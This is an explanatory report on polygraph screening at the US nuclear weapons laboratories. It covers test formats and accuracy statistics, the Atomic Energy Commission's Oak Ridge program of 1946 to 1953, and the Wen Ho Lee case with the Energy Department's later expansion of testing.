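# Polygraph Screening at the US Nuclear Weapons Laboratories and the Evidence on Its Validity

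## How a screening polygraph works and how its accuracy is measured

A polygraph records a person's breathing, sweating and cardiovascular activity while the person answers questions. An examiner infers from the record whether the answers were true. Police use polygraphs on suspects after a crime. Some government agencies also use them for screening, which means testing applicants or employees when no particular event is under investigation. The US Energy Department began screening people in its most sensitive programs in March 1999, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*.

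The Energy Department oversees the three laboratories that design and maintain the country's nuclear weapons. Government Executive's *The Weapons Laboratories* (1999) reports 7,000 employees at Los Alamos, in New Mexico, founded in 1943, and 7,500 at Sandia, in Albuquerque, founded in 1949. Sandia's staff looked after the fuses, arming mechanisms, electronics and other non-nuclear parts. Livermore, in California, opened in 1952 and is a design laboratory like Los Alamos. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the arm of the Energy Department in charge of the weapons, holds Livermore responsible for the safety and reliability of the nuclear explosives package.

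A test that could pick out a spy would appeal to the weapons laboratories, where many people work near secrets. Whether the polygraph can do this also matters to companies that develop advanced AI, which have secrets worth stealing and insiders who could steal them. The fullest treatment of the evidence is the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), called the National Academies review here.

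### An examination from start to finish

The National Research Council describes the examination the Energy Department gave in 2001. Employees received written notice at least ten working days ahead. They could consult a lawyer beforehand but had to attend alone, and they could refuse or leave at any point, at the risk of losing access to the work in question. If no issues arose, the session took about two and a half hours, most of it spent talking.

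In the pretest interview, the examiner obtained the person's consent, explained the instrument and went through every test question to settle what it meant. The person answered each question before the test began. Pretest interviews are also meant to convince the person that the instrument will catch a lie. Examiners often do this with a demonstration in which the person picks a number between three and seven, then denies having picked each number in turn while connected to the instrument. The examiner then shows that the lie stands out. The National Research Council notes that some of these demonstrations involve deceiving the person.

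The examiner then attached the sensors. Two tubes, one around the upper chest and one around the abdomen, measured breathing. Plates on two fingers measured electrodermal activity, the change in the skin's electrical conductance that comes with sweating. A blood-pressure cuff on the upper arm recorded cardiovascular activity. Each run through the questions lasted four to seven minutes, and the person answered each question "yes" or "no." The examiner deflated the cuff between runs. An examination could include many runs, and the record of each is called a chart. A supervisor monitored the session from elsewhere, and a video recording showed the chart beside the person's face.

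Afterwards the examiner formed one of three opinions. "Significant response" meant that the person had reacted to the relevant questions. As of August 2026, the Code of Federal Regulations still requires these reactions to be "consistent, significant, timely". "No significant response" meant the examiner saw no such reactions, and "no opinion" meant the data were too poor to judge. A second examiner, a supervisor and a quality-control examiner also evaluated the charts, on the same day where possible. A significant response led to more questions, another test or an investigation. Under the 2001 rule, it could not by itself justify dismissing or demoting anyone.

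### How the questions work

People differ greatly in how strongly their bodies react, so the size of a reaction means little by itself. In every format, the examiner therefore compares a person's reactions to relevant questions, which concern the matter at issue, with that person's reactions to other questions in the same run.

In the oldest format, the relevant-irrelevant test, the examiner compares reactions to a relevant question, such as "Did you rob the bank on Friday?", with reactions to a bland one, such as "Is today Monday?" Its weakness is that an innocent suspect also has reason to react more strongly to the question about the bank. The National Research Council considered the test too unstandardized to evaluate, although the National Security Agency was still using it for screening.

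Comparison questions (also called control questions) are meant to give an innocent person something to react to. In the probable-lie version, the examiner asks something like "Have you ever stolen anything?" and steers the person towards answering "no", assuming that almost everyone has. In the directed-lie version, the examiner tells the person to lie. In both versions, the theory is that an innocent person will react more to the comparison questions and a guilty person more to the relevant ones.

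The Energy Department normally began with the Test for Espionage and Sabotage (TES), a directed-lie test that came from the government's school for polygraph examiners. The Department of Defense Polygraph Institute's *A Comparison of Psychophysiological Detection of Deception Accuracy Rates* (1995), which tested the format on volunteers in a mock-espionage experiment, describes the procedure in detail. The examiner asks a question such as "Have you ever violated a minor traffic law?" Once the person admits it, the examiner asks him or her to think of a particular occasion, without describing it, and to answer "no" during the test while thinking about it. A person who denies ever doing it gets a different question.

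The TES covers four issues in two sub-tests: sabotage, espionage, disclosure of classified information and unauthorized foreign contact. Each sub-test handles two of them in a fixed order of thirteen questions:

I1, I2, S, C1, R1, R2, C2, R1, R2, C1, R1, R2, C2

In this sequence, I stands for an irrelevant question, C for a comparison question and R for a relevant one. S is a question about whether the person intends to answer the security questions truthfully, and it does not count towards the score. At 20 to 30 seconds per question, the sequence takes about four and a half to six and a half minutes, which is consistent with the Energy Department's figure for the length of a run.

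Each relevant question comes up three times. Each time, the examiner compares the reaction with the reaction to a comparison question on a seven-point scale, from +3 when the comparison question drew the much stronger reaction to −3 when the relevant question did. The first appearance of C1 does not count. The examiner then adds up the scores for each relevant question and applies these cutoffs:

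- If both totals are positive and sum to at least +4, the result is "no significant response".
- If either total is −3 or lower, or both are −2, the result is "significant response".
- Anything else is inconclusive.

So totals of +3 and +2 pass, +5 and 0 are inconclusive, and +6 and −3 do not pass, however high the first total is. The institute judged the sub-test as a whole because earlier research had shown that liars often react most to a question other than the one they are lying about. Someone who has committed sabotage, for example, may react more to the question about disclosure. The format has stayed in use, and the *NCCA Test for Espionage and Sabotage Administration Guide*, a page on the campaign site AntiPolygraph.org, identifies it as the main counterintelligence screening format at the Defense and Energy Departments. The page reproduces a government manual from 2016.

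### Testing for recognition

Another kind of polygraph test, the concealed-information test, is meant to show whether a person recognizes facts that only the culprit and the investigators know, rather than whether the person is lying. After a burglary, the examiner might ask whether the burglar came in by the front entrance, the kitchen door, the bathroom window, the balcony or a room on the second floor. The five answers are much alike to someone who was not there, but the burglar should react most to the true one.

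The concealed information test has an advantage over comparison-question tests because examiners can calculate beforehand the risk that an innocent person will appear guilty. If a question has five possible answers, an innocent person has a 1 in 5 chance of reacting most strongly to the right one by luck. The chance of doing so on five separate questions is (1/5)⁵, or about 1 in 3,000, provided the details have not leaked and the right answer is no more striking than the wrong ones.

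But the examiner needs a known incident and details of it that have stayed secret, and routine screening has neither. An examiner can't list five documents, one of which the employee sold, when nobody knows that anyone sold anything. The National Research Council allowed for one exception. If investigators suspect a group of people of ties to a known terrorist organization, an examiner could ask them about its leaders or the places where it operates.

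### Why a stronger response need not mean a lie

No bodily reaction is unique to lying, a point the National Research Council makes firmly and the inventors of the TES did not dispute. The 1995 report from the Department of Defense Polygraph Institute states that polygraph tests detect only relative degrees of arousal, not deception or guilt, which is why the result is called a "significant response" rather than "deception indicated". The report leaves the examiner to find out why a question was significant to the person, but it also asserts that deception is the most probable reason.

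People may react strongly to the relevant questions for many reasons other than lying. Being suspected of spying could end a weapons scientist's career, so "Have you committed espionage?" may well disturb an innocent scientist more than a question about taking something that belonged to somebody else. A person who has been falsely accused before, or who senses that the examiner is suspicious, may also react to the relevant questions. Blood pressure can rise in a doctor's office, and an examination room may be just as stressful. Skin conductance responds to so many things that it is hard to tie a change to any one of them. Breathing is easy to control, and changes in breathing alter both heart rate and skin conductance.

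Comparison questions are supposed to cancel out these effects. They do so only if they worry an innocent person at least as much as the relevant questions do, and the National Research Council found no independent evidence from mock-crime studies that they do. The official rationale for the TES, given by its developers, was that it measures the orienting response, the shift of attention when something new or personally significant turns up, as when people hear their own name across a noisy room. The reviewers pointed out that a test of this response should use bland comparison questions, and that examiners should not go over the questions in advance, because familiarity dulls the response. TES examiners do go over the questions in advance, and they choose comparison questions meant to provoke a reaction.

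### Incidents, employees and applicants

How much this matters depends on what the examiner is trying to find out. In a specific-incident test, the examiner asks about one known event, with questions such as "Did you take the file home yesterday?" That question has a true answer, and both the examiner and the person being tested know which event it refers to.

In a screening test, examiners ask employees questions more like "Did you ever reveal classified information to an unauthorized person?" True answers to such questions are harder to establish. The National Research Council gives the example of an employee who once carried a classified report outside a secured area for one minute without wrapping it properly, which is a security violation. One person would remember this when asked and react, while another would never think of it. The Energy Department had guidelines on what its questions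 covered, but the council found no agency with a clear and stable idea of which answers should count as lies.

Screening job applicants also requires a prediction. The employer wants to know what an applicant will do in the job, but the examiner can ask only about the past, for example "Have you ever used illegal drugs?" Even a perfectly accurate reading of the answer would not show whether drug use, or lying about it, is related to later spying. The National Research Council looked in the polygraph literature for a theory connecting the two and did not find one.

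Agencies also differ in what their tests cover. The Energy Department gives a counterintelligence-scope test, which covers espionage, sabotage, terrorism, unauthorized disclosure of classified information, unauthorized foreign contacts, and deliberate damage to government information or defense systems. Under the 2001 rule, its examiners could not ask about a person's thoughts or beliefs, or about conduct with no counterintelligence implication. Lifestyle questions go further, covering drug use, criminal activity, morality and personal conduct, according to ClearanceJobs' *NatSec@Work*, a trade magazine for people with security clearances. "Lifestyle polygraph" is a popular but unofficial name, according to the trade blog post *CI vs. Full-Scope Polygraph*; federal policy has an "expanded-scope" examination, which adds crime, drugs and the falsification of security forms to the counterintelligence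 topics.

### Counting the errors

Any test that sorts people into two groups can miss people it should flag or flag people it shouldn't. The same terms describe these errors in polygraphs and medical tests, and the National Research Council illustrates them with a test for glaucoma. People with glaucoma tend to have higher eye pressure than healthy people, but the ranges overlap, so a doctor has to choose a cutoff. In the example, a cutoff of 20 catches 90 percent of people with the disease but also flags 50 percent of people without it.

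Suppose a clinic tests 1,000 people, of whom 20 have glaucoma.

| | Glaucoma | Healthy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test positive | 18 | 490 | 508 |
| Test negative | 2 | 490 | 492 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of the people tested who have the condition, here 20 in 1,000, or 2 percent. Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the test detects, here 18 of 20, or 90 percent. The 2 it misses are false negatives, and the 490 healthy people who test positive are false positives. The predictive value is the probability that someone who tests positive has the condition. Here that is true of 18 of the 508 people who test positive, or about 3.5 percent.

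People often confuse sensitivity with predictive value. They take "the test catches 90 percent of cases" to mean that a positive result indicates a 90 percent chance of disease. If instead 200 of the 1,000 people had glaucoma, the same test with the same cutoff would catch 180 of them and flag 400 healthy people. The predictive value would rise to 31 percent solely because the disease is more common in this group. Similarly, the polygraph institute's claim that deception is the most probable reason for a significant response could be right about a group of criminal suspects and wrong about the staff of a laboratory.

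In polygraph screening, guilty people correspond to the ill and innocent people to the healthy. A false positive is an innocent person who fails, and a false negative is a guilty person who passes.

Moving the cutoff reduces one kind of error but increases the other, so a single pair of percentages does not show how good a test is. The accuracy index takes every possible cutoff into account. It is the area under the curve formed by plotting sensitivity against the share of innocent people who fail at each cutoff. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect test scores 1.0. The index is also the chance that a randomly chosen guilty person will look more suspicious on the test than a randomly chosen innocent one.

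The National Research Council calculates that a polygraph test with an accuracy index of 0.8 and a balanced cutoff correctly classifies 72.5 percent of liars and the same percentage of truthful people. With a "friendly" cutoff, only 12 percent of truthful people fail, but half of the liars pass. With a "suspicious" cutoff, 88 percent of liars fail, but so do half of the truthful people.

Choosing among these is a policy decision, but the reviewers found little awareness of this at the agencies. They also suspected that examiners could shift the balance without changing the scoring rules. Examiners had told the reviewers that they could influence how strongly a person reacts. Making an examinee more anxious has much the same effect as lowering the cutoff, but it does not appear on the score sheet.

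## Oak Ridge, 1946 to 1953

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the Energy Department's predecessor, screened workers at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, by polygraph until 1953. Oak Ridge was not a weapons laboratory, but workers at its Y-12 and K-25 plants handled enriched uranium, and the screening began as a way to stop them from taking it home. The Congressional Research Service leaves out this program and dates the department's polygraph screening from March 1999.

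The two main accounts of the program come from opposite sides. Wulf (1976), in *An Administrative History of Personnel Security Programs in the Atomic Energy Commission*, reproduces much of the AEC's June 1953 letter to Congress explaining why it had stopped the program. John G. Linehan defended the program in an article that the American Polygraph Association (1990) printed in its journal. He drew partly on conversations with Russell Chatham, the examiner who had run the program.

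### Leonarde Keeler's 690 tests

Oak Ridge first belonged to the Manhattan Engineer District, the Army organization that built the atomic bomb. In 1945, District officials wanted to guard against theft from the part of Y-12 that handled the final product. They considered and rejected radiation meters, fluoroscopes and physical searches. The polygraph seemed to offer control without hurting morale. The company operating the plant opposed it at first, but agreed when the officials promised to use the tests to protect products and information, not to uncover irrelevant facts about people.

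The contract they signed on January 6, 1946, went further than that. It was with Leonarde Keeler, the best-known polygraph examiner of the time, and it covered workers' loyalty, integrity, reliability, mental stability and suitability for employment. Keeler began testing on February 17, with Chatham assisting him. By the end of the month 690 workers had sat for the test or objected to it, with these results in the AEC's letter:

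| Result | Workers |
|---|---|
| No damaging information | 498 |
| Admitted stealing tools, supplies and so on | 75 |
| Chart suggested emotional instability | 36 |
| Admitted having used an alias | 22 |
| Knew of others who had stolen tools | 14 |
| Admitted an unreported spill | 11 |
| Admitted stealing product material | 9 |
| Knew of other unreported spills | 8 |
| Knew of others who had stolen product material | 7 |
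| Thought they had given outsiders valuable information | 5 |
| Objected to the test | 5 |

The nine admitted thefts of product material were serious, and were what the Army was looking for. But almost everything in the table came from what people told the examiners. Only the 36 findings of "emotional instability" were based on the polygraph charts, and they had nothing to do with theft. Linehan counts 129 "adverse admissions", or 18.7 percent of the workers. His total includes the seven people who reported someone else's theft, and more than half of the admissions concern stolen tools and supplies.

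The test also affected workers who had not yet taken it. One supervisor complained that people expecting a test had returned so many tools that his inventory figures no longer matched his stock.

### The 1947 memo and what followed

The AEC took over from the Army early in 1947 and had to decide whether to keep the polygraph and whether to extend its use. That June, S. R. Sapirie, who headed the Operations Division, made his recommendations in *Continued and Extended Use of the Polygraph*, a memo classified secret (Sapirie, 1947). He could not recommend the polygraph "merely to duplicate the efforts of the F.B.I." in investigating employees' character, loyalty and associations, but he did recommend it as a safeguard against theft of highly enriched material at both plants.

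Sapirie argued mainly that the polygraph would deter theft, because anyone thinking of taking uranium would face one more threat of discovery. He added that if material did go missing, loyal employees could use the test to prove their innocence, and it might help identify the thief. His support depended on a report due from Y-12 confirming that the polygraph was effective in controlling theft. He also wanted the examiners to work under a subcontract to the company operating the plants, to keep the testing within the anti-theft program.

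Polygraph testing then expanded. Chatham became a prime contractor to the AEC, with a staff of eleven examiners. They tested people at Y-12, many at K-25, the AEC's administrative employees and workers from several other contractors. Employees who handled the final product took a test every three months, and others once or twice a year, depending on their access. The examiners could test up to 100 people a day. They had six rooms in the AEC's administration building, more rooms at the plants, and two panel trucks for testing construction workers who needed emergency clearances.

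Examiners asked new applicants whether they had filled in their security forms truthfully, whether they had ever been arrested and whether they had worked for a foreign government. On later tests, they asked whether the person had revealed classified information or removed uranium since the previous test. Besides these questions about events, the examiners asked about intentions and beliefs, for example "Are you in sympathy with Communism or the Communistic form of government?" Paul Trovillo, Chatham's research director, defended such questions, arguing that intent is part of character and that trustworthiness depends on it. Sapirie had advised against this kind of loyalty check, and the Energy Department's polygraph rule later prohibited such questions.

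Chatham's firm took some precautions. Its examiners asked each person the questions at least twice, reviewers in the central office checked every chart, and an outside examiner periodically tested the firm's examiners.

Neither account gives a total for the seven years. The AEC counted 6,058 examinations from April through September 1952, or about 1,000 a month.

### The expert panel

While the tests went on at Oak Ridge, the AEC was considering whether to use them at all its sites. It invited five experts to advise it:

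- Fred Inbau, a law professor at Northwestern University
- Douglas Ellson, a psychologist at Indiana University
- LeMoyne Snyder, a physician from Lansing, Michigan
- Eugene Landis, a physiologist at Harvard Medical School
- Douglas Kelley, a professor of criminology at the University of California

The panel was not hostile to the polygraph. Inbau had written a book on lie detection with John Reid, one of the country's leading examiners.

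The AEC asked them how well the polygraph would work for judging character and loyalty, detecting thefts and other physical breaches, detecting careless disclosure of secrets, and finding defectors. According to Wulf, they thought it most valuable against physical breaches such as pilferage, which it would also deter. They were less sure about careless disclosure. They thought the polygraph might help there, and might even identify a defector, but only with competent examiners, enough time for interviews, control tests and very specific questions about loyalty. Otherwise a person might react to an irrelevant worry. They estimated its accuracy at roughly 75 percent and thought a skilled examiner could improve on that. They also warned that trained subversives and some people who habitually lie about trivial things could evade detection.

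G. A. Hardie, who worked with the AEC's Division of Biology and Medicine, summarized the panel's advice for the commission's medical advisers. The panel did not recommend routine use of the polygraph for personnel screening, but said it might be useful in detecting the theft of classified documents or material. The National Academies review reached a similar view of screening half a century later.

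The panel most likely met in early 1952. Hardie attended the April 4–5 meeting of the Advisory Committee for Biology and Medicine (1952) and may have given his report there. The House Committee on Government Operations' *Use of Polygraphs* (1964) places the panel members' comments in an annex to an AEC study from 1952–53.

### Six months of results

In 1951 the AEC reviewed the examiners' records and found them inadequate for judging whether the program worked. It set up a reporting system that used IBM machines, and the data on the 6,058 examinations from 1952 come from that system.

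In 5,850 of them, the examiner saw no significant reaction. Another 80 charts were unreadable, and the AEC granted or continued clearances for all of those people after reviewing their files. The AEC also reviewed the files of the remaining 128 people, who had reacted, and cleared 102 of them, about four out of five.

The other 26 had made admissions during the examination. Nine admitted minor falsehoods or minor breaches of security rules, and their employers reprimanded them. The other 17 were job applicants who had seriously falsified their application papers, and the contractor withdrew its requests to clear them. The AEC had not yet investigated any of the 17 and was sure an investigation would have caught them.

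The AEC also checked the investigators' reports on 5,662 of the people who had shown no reaction, and found that three had significantly falsified their security questionnaires without the polygraph detecting it. This check could reveal only what investigators had already found, so it would have missed a spy who had fooled both them and the polygraph. For the same reason, a clean file does not prove that the 102 people whom the AEC cleared had answered truthfully.

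The program's polygraph operator gave a very different account in an open letter to the commission. He wrote that 600 of 6,000 people examined had falsified or withheld information on their security questionnaires, some of it about extensive criminal records or membership in subversive organizations. He also credited the polygraph with a 70 percent fall in "loose talk" and implied that it had kept out spies who had got into other AEC sites.

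The AEC answered each point. It counted 17 people whose falsifications were serious enough to reject them, less than 0.3 percent, and had not found a single case in which the tests revealed membership in a subversive organization. The two figures may differ partly because the operator included omissions that the AEC thought trivial. The commission had no data to support the 70 percent figure, and saw no reason to credit the polygraph alone because the commission had also been teaching employees about security at the time. It called the claim about spies "without any foundation in fact".

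### Why the program ended

The AEC considered extending the Oak Ridge program to all its sites, copying another agency's program, or testing only people in especially sensitive jobs.

Other agencies' polygraph programs were poor models for the AEC because they mostly tested government employees and applicants in intelligence and security work, whereas about 92 percent of the people in the atomic energy program worked for private companies. The AEC expected far more trouble with morale, recruitment and labor relations than those agencies had.

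The AEC concluded that testing only people in the most sensitive jobs was not worth the money. It would still have had to buy equipment and train examiners, and it reasoned that an infiltrator would apply for an important job just outside the tested area. A physicist at Oak Ridge had made much the same point in 1951, saying that if he were a Communist, he would try to join a group that did not take the tests. But he concluded that everyone with equal access to secrets should take them.

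The commission judged from its Oak Ridge experience that it could expect testing everyone to bring "only an indeterminate marginal increase in security" beyond its other procedures. It decided that the substantial expense and the damage to morale and recruitment outweighed this gain. The contract ended on May 30, 1953, according to the AEC, or in April, according to Linehan.

The AEC kept the polygraph for specific security cases, on a voluntary basis and with the general manager's approval, but rarely used it. According to the House Committee on Government Operations, the AEC processed 29,300 security clearances in fiscal 1963 and used a polygraph in one.

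### The defenders' case

Linehan thought the AEC had made a mistake. His evidence includes an April 1951 survey of about 60 employees, whom plant supervisors picked, supposedly at random. Only two resented the tests as an invasion of privacy, and the scientists surveyed endorsed the program. Several respondents said knowing another test was coming would deter them from doing wrong. A secretary reported that people called her office to confess to throwing used carbon paper into the wrong wastebasket. A laboratory superintendent recalled a man who refused the test, then agreed to take it and admitted having removed a small sample of natural uranium.

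These answers are decent evidence that employees believed in the polygraph, but not that it could detect lies. Even the evidence of belief is limited, because employees whose jobs depended on passing the next test had some reason to speak well of it. One security officer who had taken nine tests guessed that loose talk had fallen by 70 percent since 1946, the same figure as in the open letter.

Chatham's firm also paid to print and mail a University of Tennessee survey in 1952, which Trovillo had suggested. The questionnaire, which again measured opinion, went to about 1,700 people with some presumed knowledge of the polygraph, and half replied. Of those, 62 percent considered it highly valid for detecting deception, including 83 percent of the polygraph examiners.

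Linehan's most detailed case is that of an engineer from New York who wanted to visit Oak Ridge in 1951. He had worked at Y-12 during the war after only a cursory background check. He reacted strongly to questions about subversive movements and associates, then told the examiner that he had had friends in the Communist Party around 1939. After further tests he admitted that he was not using his legal name. The AEC asked the FBI for a full investigation, which found, among other things, that his first wife had registered to vote as a Communist. Oak Ridge turned him away, but he kept his access to limited classified information in New York, so the AEC evidently did not think he was a spy. The polygraph session did not expose a spy, but it prompted an investigation that the AEC might not otherwise have ordered.

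Linehan's last argument is that continued testing might have prevented some of the uranium loss reported at Y-12. In January 1984 the Scripps-Howard News Service reported that 1,710 pounds of bomb-grade uranium, enough for 85 bombs, had vanished from the plant over three decades. The news service did not name its source, however, and the government kept the inventory figures classified. The uranium was not necessarily stolen, since unreported spills, which 11 of the workers Keeler tested in 1946 admitted to, would also leave an inventory short. Linehan also has no figure for losses during the years of testing to compare with the 1,710 pounds.

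## The Energy Department's program after the Wen Ho Lee case

In March 1999, the Energy Department resumed polygraph screening of nuclear weapons workers after a gap of more than 45 years because of fears that China had obtained American warhead designs. The earlier screening had focused on stolen tools and uranium.

### The suspected theft of warhead secrets

In 1995 a volunteer outside China gave the CIA a secret Chinese document containing design information on the W88, a small, advanced warhead that Trident II submarine missiles carry. According to the Congressional Research Service's *China* (2006), a report on the espionage allegations, the FBI opened an investigation that September. It came to focus on Los Alamos and on Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwan-born US citizen who worked there on computer codes for simulating thermonuclear explosions.

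In February 1998, President Clinton responded to wider worry about the laboratories with Presidential Decision Directive 61, which ordered the Energy Department to set up an independent counterintelligence office under a senior FBI official. This account comes from the unclassified summary in *Presidential Decision Directive No. 61*, by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board (PFIAB), which does not mention polygraphs. The directive itself is classified, but the Department of Energy's *Polygraph Examination Regulation* (1999) lists polygraph screening among the measures the department might adopt under it, along with financial disclosure and reports of foreign travel. Clinton seems to have left the choice to the department. Edward Curran, who had spent 35 years at the FBI, took over the new office in April 1998.

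Officials and experts disagreed about how much China had stolen. A House select committee under Representative Christopher Cox approved a classified report in December 1998 and released a public version in May 1999. The report concluded that China had stolen information on seven warheads and had design information "on a par with our own". Wolfgang Panofsky of Stanford University replied that the committee's allegations of theft were largely unsupported. The intelligence agencies took a middle position, which the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board (PFIAB) endorsed. They concluded that China had obtained classified weapons information by espionage and that this had probably sped up its program, but said nobody knew whether it had blueprints.

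None of this showed that the W88 information came from Los Alamos, let alone from Lee. By November 1999 the FBI had reportedly traced errors in the Chinese document to one of the organizations that assembled the weapons.

### Lee's polygraph of December 1998

Lee had taken a polygraph once before, in 1984, after he telephoned a Livermore scientist whom the FBI suspected of passing neutron-bomb secrets to China. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Suspected Spy Faced Inquiry 15 Years Ago*, his reactions indicated deception on seven questions. He explained his answers and passed a retest, and the FBI cleared him.

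The main source for the events of 1998 and 1999 is the Attorney General's Review Team's *Final Report* (2000), often called the Bellows report after Randy Bellows, the federal prosecutor who led the Justice Department review. Two chapters, both titled *The FBI's Investigation of Wen Ho Lee and Sylvia Lee*, cover the polygraph tests. (Sylvia Lee is Wen Ho Lee's wife.) The team strongly criticized nearly everyone involved, and found that Energy Department staff had made serious misrepresentations to the FBI at the start of the case.

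By late 1998 the FBI had been investigating for more than three years and had made little progress. Curran had assumed that Lee worked only on old weapons codes, but he learned at a briefing for the Cox committee that Lee also had access to current ones. Curran and Bill Richardson, the new Energy Secretary, wanted to remove Lee from classified work before the committee issued its report. The FBI's Albuquerque office wasn't ready to interview Lee, so Curran arranged for the department to conduct the interview and for examiners from Wackenhut, a private security company, to give the polygraph. Curran later told the review team that the interview was a "pretext to take him out of access". The team thought it close to absurd to leave such a critical step in an espionage case to a contractor.

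The test took place on December 23, 1998, the day Lee returned to work after a trip to Taiwan. The examiner asked him whether he had ever:

- committed espionage against the United States
- given classified weapons data to an unauthorized person
- had contact with anyone in order to commit espionage
- had personal contact with someone he knew to have committed it

Before the test, Lee told the examiners about a meeting he had left out of his travel report ten years earlier. While he was visiting Beijing in 1988, two Chinese weapons scientists had come to his hotel room, and one had asked him about the W88's detonation system. Lee said he had replied that he didn't know. The National Research Council takes these details from Lee's book and another book on the case, because the government withheld them.

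A man who had just told that story might well react to the two questions about contacts whether or not he had done anything wrong. The Attorney General's Review Team also objected that three of the four questions relied on the word "espionage", a legal term that a senior FBI agent in Albuquerque thought confusing in a polygraph test.

Lee answered "no" to all four questions, and the examiner concluded that he was not being deceptive. FBI agents were waiting in another room to question him if he failed. They heard that he "blew it away", and one of them came to believe that the FBI had the wrong man. Nobody had planned for Lee to pass, and when two agents asked Curran beforehand what would happen if he did, Curran told them that it wasn't going to happen. The department still suspended Lee's access to classified information the next day, and Curran gave the FBI 30 days to resolve the case.

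### From a pass to a fail

On January 22, 1999, the FBI's Albuquerque office wrote to headquarters that Lee had cooperated, passed the polygraph and signed a sworn statement, and that he did not appear to be the person who had given away the W88 information. The review team called this conclusion premature, since the agents had not yet searched Lee's computer files or interviewed his wife. The agents also had not had anyone check the polygraph charts, which had sat in the Energy Department's Albuquerque office for a month before an agent collected them the day the office wrote to headquarters.

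The manager of the department's polygraph program had meanwhile reviewed the charts and could not reproduce the first result. The manager's formal conclusion was "no opinion", but in an e-mail to Curran the manager wrote that Lee had certainly not committed espionage or handed over weapons data. The manager was worried about Lee's answers on contacts, however, and recommended retesting him on those. On February 2 the FBI's polygraph unit reported that Lee "did not pass the exam", but cautioned that it could not officially evaluate a test it had not controlled.

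The department was arranging that day to send Lee back to his old job. Curran telephoned an FBI official to ask whether there was anything he needed to know first. The official said no, then called back two hours later to report that Lee had failed the polygraph.

Within six weeks, government examiners and contractors had read the same charts as a pass, as no opinion and as a fail. Attkisson reports in *Wen Ho Lee's Problematic Polygraph* (CBS News) that two colleagues of the original examiner had also reviewed the charts and agreed that Lee passed. She showed the scores to Richard Keifer, chairman of the American Polygraph Association and a former head of the FBI's polygraph program. He called them "crystal clear" and said he had never been able to score anyone so high for truthfulness. He said examiners should never disagree that widely about one chart, so somebody must have made an error.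 The National Research Council was more cautious, because the government had not released the charts, and nobody can tell which reading was right without them. But Keifer's point holds whichever reading was right. If skilled examiners can disagree this much in such a closely watched case, a routine screening result deserves even less confidence.

The FBI gave Lee its own test on February 10. Its examiner judged him deceptive on two questions and reached no conclusion on two others. The questions remain largely classified, but one was reportedly about whether he had given two sensitive weapons codes to an unauthorized person. According to the National Research Council, the examiner apparently used the relevant-irrelevant format, which tends to make innocent suspects appear deceptive.

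### The search and the prosecution

On March 5, during a day-long interview, Lee agreed to let the FBI search his office. The search led investigators to discover that he had copied weapons codes from the classified computer network to an unclassified one, and from there to portable tapes. No polygraph had revealed this. Lee could have truthfully answered "no" to all four of the December questions and still have made the tapes.

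Two days later the FBI interrogated Lee again, this time to get a confession. According to Attkisson, one agent told him at least 30 times that he had failed his polygraphs. The agent also reminded him of Julius and Ethel Rosenberg, whom the government executed after they denied committing espionage. Lee did not confess. Los Alamos fired him on March 8, and Richardson gave the failed February polygraph as one of the reasons.

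In December 1999 a federal grand jury indicted Lee on 59 felony counts of mishandling nuclear weapons information. Some counts came under the Espionage Act, which also covers unlawfully keeping defense information, but none accused him of passing secrets to a foreign country. At a hearing that month, prosecutors conceded that he had passed the Energy Department's polygraph but said he had failed the FBI's.

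Lee spent 278 days in jail, much of it in solitary confinement, while the case against him weakened. His lawyers showed that the files had not carried a Secret or Confidential classification when he copied them. A weapons expert testified that 99 percent of the information was publicly available. On September 13, 2000, Lee pleaded guilty to one count and went free, and the judge apologized for the way the government had held him. Seven of the tapes were never found. Lee said he had made them as backups and thrown them away.

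As at Oak Ridge, the useful information from the polygraph sessions came from what the person told the examiner. Lee disclosed the hotel-room meeting in conversation before the December test, and the review team thought that what he told the FBI's examiner in February was also valuable. The test results did harm whether or not Lee was truthful. If he was, the FBI's "fail" contributed to his interrogation and the loss of his job. If he was not, Wackenhut's "pass" nearly ended the investigation.

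### From 800 people to 20,000

The department issued its first screening requirement on March 17, 1999, nine days after Los Alamos fired Lee. Over the next nineteen months the number of people it covered rose, fell and rose again. The figures here are those of the Congressional Research Service in its report on the polygraph program:

| Date | Step | People covered |
|---|---|---|
| March 1999 | First screening program | About 800 |
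| August 1999 | Proposed rule adding more contractor employees | 3,000 |
| October 1999 | Section 3154 of the 2000 defense act | 13,000 |
| December 1999 | Richardson's plan | About 800 |
| October 2000 | Section 3135 of the 2001 defense act | More than 20,000 |

Other sources give different counts. The Washington Post article *Energy Dept. Polygraph Program Expanded* (Pincus, 2000) puts the 1999 requirement at 15,000 people and the later total at nearly 20,000. According to the Congressional Research Service's report on China, Richardson cut the number from more than 5,000 to about 1,000, and then to 800. Some of these figures probably count everyone eligible for a test, and others only the people the department meant to test soon.

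Members of Congress had doubts of their own. In May 1999 the Senate Intelligence Committee called for alternatives because of the polygraph's "potential unreliability", according to FAS's *Polygraph Policy*, a collection of documents from the Federation of American Scientists. But that October, Congress, in the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2000*, took the decision out of the Energy Secretary's hands. Section 3154 made the test compulsory for everyone in two kinds of program:

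- Special Access Programs, which put extra safeguards around particular secrets
- the Personnel Security Assurance Program, for people with access to large quantities of nuclear material

People joining the programs had to take a polygraph test before they could start. People already in the programs had to take one within five years of first getting access, and at least every five years after that.

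The requirement therefore applied to guards and the truck drivers who moved nuclear material, as well as to weapons designers. Richardson (1999), in *Counterintelligence Polygraph Implementation Plan*, tried to concentrate the testing on about 800 people, including counterintelligence staff, weapons scientists and engineers in the most sensitive programs, and security inspectors. He also included staff whose jobs allowed them to move unclassified files off classified computers, a choice that fits what the FBI had found in Lee's office. Political appointees with the same access had to take the test too.

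Richardson's plan set priorities for testing but acknowledged that the new legal requirement still applied. According to Pincus, he hoped to test 800 laboratory employees immediately and 2,200 other people later, and he asked Congress to ease the law to allow this. Instead, in October 2000, Congress extended the requirement to about 5,000 more employees with access to "sensitive compartmented information", which is highly classified intelligence such as intercepted communications. State Department employees with the same access did not have to take a polygraph. Richardson could grant waivers, but only for 120 days at a time and after giving his criteria to congressional committees.

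The program's breadth interfered with its purpose. More than 3,000 new guards and drivers had to pass a polygraph before they could begin work, although they had already been through background investigations and drug tests. A senior department official told Pincus that these tests had delayed the testing of scientists because the department had too few examiners for both groups.

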